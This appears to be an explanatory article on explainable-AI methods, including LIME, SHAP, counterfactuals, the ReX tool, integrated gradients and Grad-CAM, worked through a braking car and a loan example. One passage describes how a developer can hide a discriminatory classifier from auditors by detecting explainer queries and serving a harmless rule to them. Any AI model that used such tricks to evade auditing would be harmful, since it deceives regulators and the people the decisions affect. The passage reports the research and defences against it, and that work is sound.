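# Inside, outside and hybrid explanations of AI and autonomous system behaviour

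## What is the difference between an outside, an inside and a hybrid explanation?

Explainable AI is the study of how people can find out why an automated system produced a given output or took a given action. These systems include classifiers, which sort inputs such as loan applications or X-ray images into categories, as well as language models, robots and self-driving cars. Many of them contain neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of numerical weights learned from examples. Nobody can work out what such a program does by reading through its weights, as a programmer can with ordinary code. People often still need the reasons for its behaviour. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions clinicians who must judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, developers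 looking for the cause of an error, and lenders in the United States, who by law must give a consumer the principal reasons for refusing a loan.

Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on an empty road, and the manufacturer wants to know why. An engineer replays the recorded scene through the driving software with the shadow of a bridge removed, and the car no longer brakes. When the engineer restores the shadow and removes a parked van instead, the car brakes again. The engineer has learned that the braking depended on the shadow without looking inside the software. This is an outside explanation, which uses only a system's inputs, outputs or observed behaviour.

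A second engineer opens the record of the car's detector, the neural network that finds road users in the camera image. The entry for that moment is "pedestrian, 0.62", where the number is a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network supports the label. An inside explanation, like this one, draws on the system's own computation. It can use weights, code, plans, logged internal states, or activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The entry shows how the software interpreted the scene, which the replay could not show, but it doesn't show what in the image produced the score.

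Suppose the car's designers had fed the neural detector's output into a written rule that says to brake if a pedestrian in the path scores above 0.5. The detector would be as hard to read as before, but anyone could check that a score of 0.62 required braking. This car would be a hybrid system, in which an opaque part and a transparent part make the decision together. If the designers had used a single network that runs straight from camera to brakes, there would be no rule to check, and possibly no entry labelled "pedestrian".

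The two engineers can also pool their findings. If the score drops below 0.5 once the shadow is removed, they can explain most of what happened: the shadow led the detector to report a pedestrian, and the rule then applied the brakes. This is a combined explanation because it uses both outside and inside evidence to explain one system.

### Who explains what to whom

The detector's entry, "pedestrian, 0.62", is an internal state if we are explaining the car, but it is the output if we are explaining the detector alone. Whether an explanation counts as inside or outside therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the thing explained, and it helps to decide on that boundary first.

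Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) offer vocabulary for describing explanations in *In Terms of Explainability*. The explainer provides the information, the explainee (the audience) receives it, and the explanandum is what needs explaining, which may be a whole system or one aspect of it. They define an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative member of a target group understand the explanandum, in some context and for some goal. An explainable system has the means to produce such an explanation about a system, either itself or another one. Leue and colleagues say that allowing the two systems to differ departs from all the earlier definitions they compared.

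Leue and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine in a networked home. Bob tries several times to order a coffee at the machine, then gives up. Later, an app on his phone reports that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The app is the explainer and the machine is the system being explained, and the explanation comes at a different time and place from the failure. They call a system self-explainable when it is also the explainer. The braking car could be explained either way. A laboratory that replays the footage is a separate explainer, while a dashboard message to the passenger comes from the car itself.

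Towards the end, the paper tightens its definition to count only provably correct information that measurably improves understanding as an explanation. This suits software for which engineers have a verified model. For neural networks, it would rule out most of what researchers call explanations, because their correctness is usually in dispute. The looser definition is more useful here, with correctness measured afterwards.

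### What the explainer can see, and what the designer intended

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, distinguish three levels of access that an explainer can have to a system. With black-box access, the explainer can see only the system's inputs and outputs, not its architecture, gradients or other internals. With white-box access, it can inspect any layer of the model. Grey-box access lies between these, with the owner disclosing some extra information, such as the gradient, which measures how much an output score would change if each input value changed very slightly. The outputs available with black-box access can also be limited. Chockler and colleagues point out that a proprietary classifier may disclose only its top-ranked category, leaving the explainer without a score.

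The gradient does not fit neatly into either the inside or the outside category. It comes from the model's own calculation, and the owner can withhold it. But two networks that compute exactly the same function have the same input gradients, even if their weights differ, so an input gradient alone does not reveal how a network computes its output.

How much access an explainer has to a system is a separate question from whether anyone built the system to be readable, though the literature often conflates the two. A transparent model is one whose decision procedure a person can follow directly, such as a short list of rules. A post hoc explanation is one produced for a system that is not transparent. Chockler and colleagues use the term for methods that explain models that have "not been designed with explainability in mind". This definition does not limit what the explainer may look at.

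Other authors do tie outside explanation to post hoc explanation. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), a review of 105 studies, says that post hoc methods explain behaviour "retrospectively from the outside". The handbook entry *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design* (Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol) treats "black box explanation" and "post-hoc explanation" as synonyms. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) notes that behavioural methods are often called "post-hoc".

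A post hoc method can use a model's internals, so "post hoc" does not mean the same as "outside". Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers, carries gradient information back to the network's last convolutional layer (one of the layers that detect visual patterns) and highlights the regions of the image that mattered. It is post hoc because it works on networks that were not designed to be readable, yet it needs access to an internal layer. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, list as post hoc both LIME, which probes a model through its inputs and outputs, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the layers. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, places post hoc methods at two levels, behavioural and internal.

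Part of the trouble may lie in the phrase "black box". Pratesi and colleagues observe that people use it of systems that are proprietary, hence inaccessible, or too complicated to understand. These are different obstacles. A court order or a contract can remove secrecy but does nothing about complexity. If the two questions stay apart, all four combinations turn out to exist:

| | Explainer sees only inputs and outputs | Explainer sees the internals |
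|---|---|---|
| **Model not built to be readable** | Hide parts of an image and watch whether the label changes | Apply Grad-CAM to the network's last convolutional layer |
| **Model built to be readable** | Query a lender's decision tree through a web form | Follow the tree from its first question to its verdict |

The lender's tree is the case that tends to get lost. It is perfectly transparent, and it is a black box to the applicant.

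"Post hoc" can also refer to timing. Leue and colleagues call an explanation post hoc when it comes after the event and ante hoc when it comes before. The dashboard message "braking because a pedestrian is ahead" would then be post hoc if it appeared a second late, even if the car ran entirely on readable rules. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone what an explainer looked at and have to check the method.

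### The three-way scheme of 1995

The idea of sorting explanations by how far they reach into a system predates the present wave of neural networks. In the early 1990s researchers were already turning trained networks into if-then rules, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) classified the methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Their scheme, as summarised by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, used the word translucency for how deeply a method examines the network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that connect its inputs with its outputs. Decompositional methods extract rules for each unit inside the network and then merge them. Eclectic methods also examine the internal units, but produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs.

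According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), Craven and Shavlik introduced the pedagogical approach in 1994 by treating rule extraction as a learning problem, with the network as the teacher and its function as the thing to learn. The approach produces what is now called a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates an opaque one and that people read in its place.

Pedagogical methods often correspond to outside explanations, decompositional methods to inside ones and eclectic methods to combined ones. One exception is a method by Sebastian Thrun. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, lists it among the pedagogical algorithms, and its rules do map inputs directly to outputs. But Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, obtains them by tracking which ranges of activation are possible in every layer, a calculation that uses all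 the weights and biases. This white-box access lets Thrun prove that a rule holds for every input it covers, whereas an outsider with a finite number of queries could only report having found no exception so far. The 1995 label evidently depends on the form of the rules as much as on the evidence behind them, but a label for access has to depend on the evidence.

The scheme also had gaps. Zhou reports that Tickle and others added a fourth category, "compositional", in 1998, mainly for methods that extract state machines from recurrent networks (networks that process sequences) and that fitted none of the original three. The scheme also covers only rules from neural networks, not a robot's plans or a car's logs.

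However, the 1995 taxonomy separated what a method reads from how the network was built more clearly than some later taxonomies do. It had a dimension called portability for whether a method requires a special training regime or network design. El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare this dimension with the modern distinction between intrinsic and post hoc.

### Three uses of the word "hybrid"

*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) calls eclectic methods "eclectic or hybrid", and El Mekkaoui and colleagues also describe them as hybrid, but these methods are different from hybrid systems. An explainer using an eclectic method studies an entirely opaque network in two ways, which yields a combined explanation. A hybrid system, such as the braking car with a written rule, is a machine that is itself mixed, whether or not anybody asks for an explanation.

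Some work combines inside and outside explanations. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, classifies an approach as hybrid if it pairs post hoc analysis with a concept-based model, which makes its decision through human-readable concepts. The paper notes that such approaches can have several valid labels at once.

Control engineers use "hybrid" in an older sense, for a system that mixes discrete steps with continuous change, like a heater that switches on and off while the room's temperature drifts. Many cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical processes, are hybrid in this sense. In Leue and colleagues' coffee machine, for example, the software makes discrete decisions while the water tank fills and empties continuously. Every self-driving car is also hybrid in this sense, even if a single opaque network drives it, so calling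 a car hybrid in this way doesn't indicate how readable it is.

### What makes one explanation better than another

Four properties help to compare two different explanations of the braking: output fidelity, mechanism fidelity, access requirement and comprehensibility.

Output fidelity is how often an explanation correctly predicts the system's output. Zhou gives the usual formula for extracted rules. If f_N(x) is the network's answer to input x and f_R(x) is the rules' answer, then fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)] over a set of test inputs. Accuracy has the same form, with the correct answer h(x) in place of the network's. Wherever the network is wrong, rules that give the correct answer gain accuracy but lose fidelity. For example, the car braked on an empty road, so a surrogate that recommends driving on is correct but useless for explaining why the car stopped.

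Mechanism fidelity is how well an explanation describes the computation that actually produced the output. High output fidelity does not guarantee it, because different computations can produce the same output, just as many sorting algorithms put a list in the same order (Olah, 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). Olah demonstrates this with transcoders, simplified stand-ins that researchers train to reproduce what part of a network computes. In the example, the original network computes absolute values, with one unit for positive numbers and one for negative numbers in each position. When a single data point was repeated until it made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that detected that point and output a memorised answer, although the original network has no such feature. Olah stresses that the note is preliminary, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders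 are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in a small logical network whose workings were known in advance. The transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still matched the network's behaviour.

Both examples are inside explanations, and both misdescribe the system's internals. Access to the internals makes it possible to check mechanism fidelity but does not guarantee it. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, describe explanations that come from the decision process itself as the accurate, "true" ones, at a given level of abstraction. That is fair for a decision tree, where the explainer reads the steps that the system carried out. With a large network, the explainer nearly always reads a simplified picture of the internals, which can mislead.

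Researchers often write "faithfulness" without saying which of the two fidelities they mean, and their tests can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues compare two common tests for explanations that single out part of an input as important. Sufficiency is how much of the model's score remains when only that part is kept, and comprehensiveness is how much of the score is lost when that part is deleted. A cue that is enough on its own does well on sufficiency, but it does badly on comprehensiveness if other cues can replace it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a claim that a method is "faithful" means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

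The access requirement is what the explainer must be allowed to see or query, and how much. Chockler and colleagues note that methods that work by altering inputs often need many runs of the model. Replaying the braking scene requires the footage and a working copy of the software. Access may also depend on planning, since the detector's entry exists only if somebody arranged beforehand for the car to keep it.

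Comprehensibility is how well the intended audience can understand and use the explanation. Researchers who study rule extraction measure it by counting rules and the conditions in each, which is convenient but doesn't take the reader into account. Pratesi and colleagues point out that a decision tree is comprehensible only if it is small and the reader has some technical training and knows the subject, so a tree that is clear to its engineers may mean nothing to a customer. Beyer and colleagues describe a trade-off between comprehensibility and completeness, since a complete explanation would amount to a report of everything the system did. Sheh and Monteath give the extreme example of a program that dumps its entire memory after every instruction, which would be complete but unusable. The passenger in the braking car is probably content with "it mistook a shadow for a person", but the engineer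 who has to repair the detector will want the scores for every frame.

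## How can a classifier be explained from its inputs and outputs alone?

The main black-box techniques for explaining a classifier differ in which inputs they try and how they condense the results into a readable explanation. An invented loan classifier illustrates the differences. It approves applicants who have a high income and also have low debt or long employment. One applicant meets all three conditions and gets the loan. An explainer could try all eight possible applications, but a classifier that takes sixty measurements or a photograph has far too many possible inputs for that.

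### A readable imitation of the whole classifier

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network. TREPAN labels each training example with the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The tree starts as a single node that holds all these examples. TREPAN repeatedly extends the tree at the node n with the most room for better imitation, measured by reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is how often the tree already agrees with the network there.

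An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, because every question divides the remaining data. TREPAN generates more cases when a node has fewer than a set minimum, 1,000 in the experiments, before choosing the question there. To make a case, it draws a random value for each feature, subject to the answers that lead to that node, and queries the network for the label. A branch ends when it is very probable that nearly all the cases there belong to one class, and the tree stops growing at a size limit that the user sets.

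A question can test whether at least m of n conditions hold, so two questions are enough to reproduce the lender's rule. The first is whether income is high, and the second is whether at least one of low debt and long employment holds.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, with at most 15 questions per tree. The trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. In the largest task, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, the TREPAN trees averaged 10 questions, against 155 for trees that the standard program C4.5 learned directly from the data. The TREPAN trees were also slightly more accurate (91.4% against 90.3%). They disagreed with the network on about one case in thirteen, and they cannot explain the network's decisions in those cases.

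### Simple models of one decision

A small decision tree can't reproduce every detail of a complicated classifier's behaviour. In *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2019) propose starting from individual decisions instead. They assume that the boundary between approval and refusal may be very complex overall but is probably simple near any one case. If it were complex around every case, they argue, the classifier would probably have overfitted its training data.

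LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, depends on the same assumption. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then switches off random selections of parts, queries the classifier on each variation, and fits a simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

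Here f is the classifier, x the original input, z a variation of it, and z′ the list of parts still switched on in z. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between variation and original grows, so nearby variations count most. Ω(g) penalises the complexity of the model g, in practice by capping the number of parts with a non-zero weight. g is usually linear, so the user sees a short list of parts, each with a positive or negative weight.

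Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This one explanation revealed a flaw in the data that was not apparent from the accuracy score. But LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the parts it divides the input into, such as words or image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain because the tone covers the whole photograph.

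The width σ also matters, as the loan example shows. If σ is so narrow that only applications with a single change count, LIME gives income a weight of 1 and the other two conditions 0, because losing the high income reverses the decision and losing either of the others does not. If σ is so wide that all eight applications count equally, a linear fit with a constant term gives income a weight of 3/4 and the other two conditions 1/4 each, even though the lender's rule is the same.

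SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, replaces this choice with Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The function v(S) is the classifier's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. In effect, the formula switches the features from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output when feature i is switched.

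In the loan example, the baseline is an applicant who meets none of the conditions. The three features can be added in six orders. Income turns refusal into approval in the four orders where it comes second or third. Debt does so in one order (income, debt, employment), and employment in one (income, employment, debt). The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for income, 1/6 for debt and 1/6 for employment. They add up to 1, the difference between the approval (1) and the baseline's refusal (0).

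Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties listed in *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025). The attributions add up to the model's output (local accuracy), an absent feature gets zero (missingness), and a feature whose contribution grows does not lose credit (consistency). The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature, so KernelSHAP, a common version, estimates the values by fitting a LIME-style model. In this fit, a variation with k of the M features switched on has the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With three features, every partial application gets the weight 1/3, and the fit again returns 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

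However, uniqueness doesn't remove the need to choose a baseline. If the baseline applicant already had low debt, income would receive the full 1 and employment 0, because high income alone would then be enough for approval.

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that changes the output. The explainer picks a distance d, searches for the input x′ that minimises d(x, x′) among those with f(x′) ≠ f(x), and reports how x′ differs from x. For the approved applicant, the smallest change is to a low income, since no other single change leads to refusal. If income stays the same, the smallest change that leads to refusal is to both high debt and short employment.

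Counterfactuals are most useful to people whom a system has turned down, because they suggest what to change. Someone must again choose how to measure distance, for example by deciding whether a €5,000 raise is a smaller change than two more years in the same job. Pedreschi and colleagues' own method, LORE, pairs a local rule with a counterfactual, so the applicant would learn which conditions led to approval and which change would undo it.

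The simple counterfactual test is known to miss causes when either of two factors would have been enough alone. Chen (2024), in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, gives the example of a walker soaked by both the rain and a passing car. The walker would still have got wet if only one of them had been absent, so neither seems to be a cause. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality deals with this by allowing other facts to change first. With the car gone, the rain makes the difference. If n other things must change before a factor becomes decisive, its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + n). Low debt and long employment, like the rain and the car, each become decisive once the other is gone, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Income is decisive without any other change, so its responsibility is 1.

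### Why correct methods disagree

An explainer can also look for the smallest set of conditions that guarantees the approval, instead of asking what would undo it. The loan has two minimal sufficient sets, {income, debt} and {income, employment}. Chockler and colleagues define a factor's sufficient responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it, so all three factors get 1/2.

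| Method | Income | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very narrow neighbourhood | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, all eight applications equal | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley values, all-false baseline | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sufficient responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All of these rows are correct, but they are answers to different questions. Shapley values give income four times the weight of debt because income belongs to both sufficient sets and so tips the decision in more of the orders. Sufficient responsibility gives income and debt equal weight because it depends only on the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains each factor, not on how many such sets there are. A lender that has to justify the approval needs a sufficient set, whereas an applicant who worries about losing the loan needs the counterfactual.

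None of the five rows shows which inputs the program read. Suppose the lender's program checks income, then debt, and reads the employment record only if debt is high. For this applicant, it never read the employment record. Another program might check employment before debt and still give the same output for every application. No number of queries can tell the two programs apart, and every row treats debt and employment alike.

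### How ReX finds the pixels that suffice

Chockler and colleagues built ReX, a tool that searches for sufficient sets in images. If a classifier labels a photograph "peacock", ReX looks for a part of the image just large enough to get the same label, perhaps the patterned tail.

ReX treats the classifier as a causal model with two layers. The first layer has a binary variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original colour and 0 if a fixed masking value replaces it. The second layer is a single variable O, which is 1 if the partly masked image gets the same top label as the original. An explanation is a set of pixels that makes O equal 1 when all other pixels are masked, and that contains no smaller set with the same effect. Checking whether a set meets this definition is co-NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely, and ReX approximates explanations instead.

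The search begins with a random cut of the image into four rectangles. These have 15 non-empty combinations, and ReX queries the classifier on 14 of them, since the fifteenth is the whole image. Each rectangle then receives a responsibility. A rectangle that is sufficient alone gets 1, and two that are sufficient only together get 1/2 each. (The pseudocode in the paper uses a different rule, 1/(k + 1), where k counts the rectangles that ReX has to mask before this one becomes decisive. Read literally, that is the older degree of responsibility, and it would give 1 to each of two indispensable rectangles.)

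ReX then cuts each responsible rectangle into four again and repeats the test on the pieces. When it needs two rectangles together, it keeps one intact while it subdivides the other, and then swaps them. If several combinations pass, by default it continues with only the smallest. A search ends when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility.

A random cut may run through the object that matters, so ReX repeats the search from 20 starting partitions by default and averages the results. In each round, it spreads a rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels. In a photograph of a bus with a person in front, one round gave only a crude patch. Ten rounds gave two peaks, one on either side of the person, and after a hundred rounds the rear tyre stood out.

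Finally, ReX ranks the pixels by responsibility, starts from a fully masked image, and restores pixels in that order until the original label returns. The restored pixels are the explanation. They are sufficient for that label when the same mask covers the rest of the image, because ReX has checked them with the classifier, but a few may be unnecessary. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

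The same idea can explain why a classifier reports that something is absent. Chockler and Halpern's *Explaining Image Classifiers* describes this as difficult for other approaches. Chen gives the example of a brain scan labelled "no tumour". ReX can return a grid of pixels the colour of healthy tissue, spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them. Text is harder, because hiding a single "no" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph.

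### ReX against eight other tools

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three image classifiers (ResNet50, a vision transformer and ConvNext-Large) and four image sets. They used three standard sets (ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD) and made a fourth, "Photobombing", by placing black patches over ImageNet pictures. They compared ReX with eight other tools, including LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE (which masks images at random), as well as tools that need more access to the model, such as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation ran only on ResNet50.

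They compared the size of the explanations and also an insertion score. To get the score, they restored pixels in the order of each tool's ranking and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence rose. The score can exceed 1, because some partial images inspire more confidence than the full one. These are the ImageNet results for the three leading tools on ResNet50:

| Network | Measure | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME |
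|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Mean area | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| | Insertion | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer | Mean area | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% |
| | Insertion | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| ConvNext-Large | Mean area | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| | Insertion | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

ReX had the smallest mean area in all twelve combinations of network and image set. It had the best insertion score in only seven of them, and LIME beat it on all four image sets with the vision transformer.

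Size is also the measure that suits ReX best, because of the tools compared, only ReX is designed to find a minimal sufficient set. Chockler and colleagues added ReX's extraction step to the others so that all the tools could be tested in the same way. KernelSHAP needed 67% of the average ImageNet picture with ResNet50, but it was never meant to produce small patches.

Grad-CAM produces its map almost instantly, but the extra extraction step brings its total to about 4 seconds. ReX takes about 6 seconds in total, a modest increase for a method that doesn't use the network's internals.

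Size and insertion depend only on the classifier's outputs, so neither measures mechanism fidelity. A third measure, deletion, removes the top-ranked pixels first and gives a better score the faster confidence falls. Chockler and colleagues reject it as a test of quality, using a picture of a starfish with four separate regions that each suffice for the label. Confidence stays high until all four are removed, however good the ranking is. This is the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness that Shanklin and colleagues proved in general.

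The Photobombing set is a more independent check, because the black patches should contribute nothing to the label. With ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM.

### Test inputs that never occur

All of these techniques can query the classifier on inputs that would never arise in practice. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it could generate a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. LIME adds random noise to tabular data, and SHAP combines one person's values with other people's. Training did not determine how the classifier should respond to such inputs, so its answers may reveal little about real cases. Chockler and colleagues reply that a photograph is still valid when something is in front of its subject. This is convincing when a pedestrian is in front of a bus, but less so when a mask covers 97%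 of the image.

A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between real and artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and expects a regulator to examine it with these tools. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish real records from the artificial variations the tools generate. Their system uses the discriminatory rule on real records and a harmless rule on everything else. LIME and SHAP query mostly artificial records, so they describe mostly the harmless rule.

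In one experiment, which used COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, the hidden rule predicted that defendants would reoffend if and only if they were African American. When the harmless rule depended on a single unrelated feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every held-out defendant, and SHAP did so for 84%. With two unrelated features, the attack removed race from first place in SHAP's ranking for only 67%, because SHAP's attributions for each prediction have to add up to a fixed total and so tend to spread over several features.

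The attack on LIME left every decision on real records unchanged. The attack on SHAP changed 9% of the discriminatory system's decisions on COMPAS records and 25% in a dataset about crime in American communities. A simple count of real decisions by race would have exposed the discrimination without any explanation tool.

Chauhan and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results and proposed a defence that multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The detector has to be quite accurate before it fools LIME, whereas it begins to fool SHAP at a lower accuracy, but more gradually. The combination kept detecting race more reliably than either method alone. However, they tested it only against detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair test needs a detector built to fool the combination.

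*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a more basic remedy, which is to query only inputs that resemble real data, so that a detector has no unrealistic queries to pick out. But when features are correlated, this can lead an explanation to attribute patterns in the population to the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that the version of SHAP that respects correlations can give a large attribution to a feature the model ignores. If race and postcode are correlated in the data, for example, a model that uses only postcode can appear to use race.

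Better queries don't help if the company runs the explainer itself. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 attack that gives auditors and affected people different LIME neighbourhoods. It also reports a proof that an unfair model can be given fair-looking explanations, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

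### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Correlated features also limit what honest explainers can offer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a formal check in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose low debt and long employment nearly always go together in the lender's records. One training run may produce a model that relies on debt, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on employment. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can't be stable. This is a serious problem for a lender that retrains monthly and wants to give customers consistent reasons, but it doesn't rule out explaining the model in use today.

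The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a single model. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if a model that only adds up separate effects gets the attributions of those effects.

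Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, an applicant scores 0.7, and the baseline average is 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be +0.2, the difference between the two, whether the score is rising or falling at that income. The applicant therefore can't tell from the attribution whether earning more would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem persists with many features. For any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the applicant, such as rising and falling, a rich enough class of models contains a model of each kind with exactly the same attribution, because changes far from the applicant can cancel the difference. Any test based on the attribution alone then satisfies specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, which is no better than guessing without looking at the model. The result requires only that the baseline include cases outside the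 applicant's neighbourhood and that the models be able to form certain piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

To test whether the worst-case theorem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the attributions showed if increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

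These results are evidence against using an attribution to predict what happens when a feature changes. They don't undermine SHAP's arithmetic as a way to divide up a difference from a baseline, or ReX's claim that a set of pixels is sufficient, which ReX tests directly.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest another outside method as a remedy. The user decides exactly what to find out, then queries the model many times near the case being explained. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. For a single feature, by their formula, n random queries have at least a 1 − 0.6ⁿ chance of detecting such an effect, so five queries give at least 92%. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they calculate that a 90% chance takes about 20,000 queries,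 and this grows exponentially with the number of features.

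## What does access to a model's internals add?

Suppose two lenders use the loan rule from the previous section, which approves applicants with a high income who also have low debt or long employment. The first lender's program checks whether the applicant has low debt or long employment, then checks whether income is also high. The second lender's program checks for high income with low debt, checks separately for high income with long employment, and approves if either check succeeds. The programs agree on all eight possible applications, so queries can't distinguish them.

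The two programs behave differently when a part inside them breaks. If the first program's intermediate result sticks at "no", the program refuses every applicant, including one who meets all three conditions. If one of the second program's checks sticks at "no", the other check still approves that applicant. An engineer who plans to edit the program needs to know which of the two it is. This is a question of mechanism fidelity, and several well-known inside methods don't answer it.

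### Gradients and Grad-CAM

A single backward pass through a network gives the input gradient, the output's sensitivity to each input value. To calculate it for the loan rule, let each condition take any value from 0 to 1, replace "a and b" with a × b, and replace "a or b" with a + b − ab. With i for high income, d for low debt and e for long employment, the programs compute:

- first program: i(d + e − de)
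- second program: id + ie − i²de

For the approved applicant, i, d and e are all 1. The first program's gradient is 1 for income and 0 for the other two conditions. The second program's gradient is 0 for all three, as if none of them mattered. Either of its two checks is enough on its own, so a very small fall in income hardly changes the output. This problem is called saturation.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input b to the real input x and adds up the gradient on the way:

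IG_k(x) = (x_k − b_k) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_k] dα

Here f is the network's output, x_k is the kth input value, and α is the fraction of the line travelled. If the baseline is 0 for every condition, then i, d and e all equal α along the line. The first program's gradient for income is 2α − α², which integrates to 2/3, and the gradients for debt and employment integrate to 1/6 each. These are the Shapley values from the previous section. For the second program, the same calculation gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

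Integrated gradients therefore distinguish the two programs, but only because the smoothed formulas differ at points between the eight real applications. With i = 1/2 and d = e = 1, the first formula gives 1/2 and the second gives 3/4. An outsider who could submit i = 1/2 would find the same difference. The gradient mainly adds speed, since one backward pass can replace thousands of queries.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks further in. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces many small maps, each of which shows where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each map A_k a weight w_k, which is the gradient of the label's score y with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

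heat map = max(0, Σ_k w_k × A_k)

Finally, it stretches the result over the original picture. In ResNet50, the last maps have 7 × 7 cells for a standard 224 × 224 pixel picture, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. The heat map shows roughly where the useful patterns were, but it reduces everything the network does with a pattern afterwards to a single weight. The extra access also doesn't guarantee a better result, as ReX's much smaller patches on the vision transformer showed.

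### Heat maps that survive the loss of the weights

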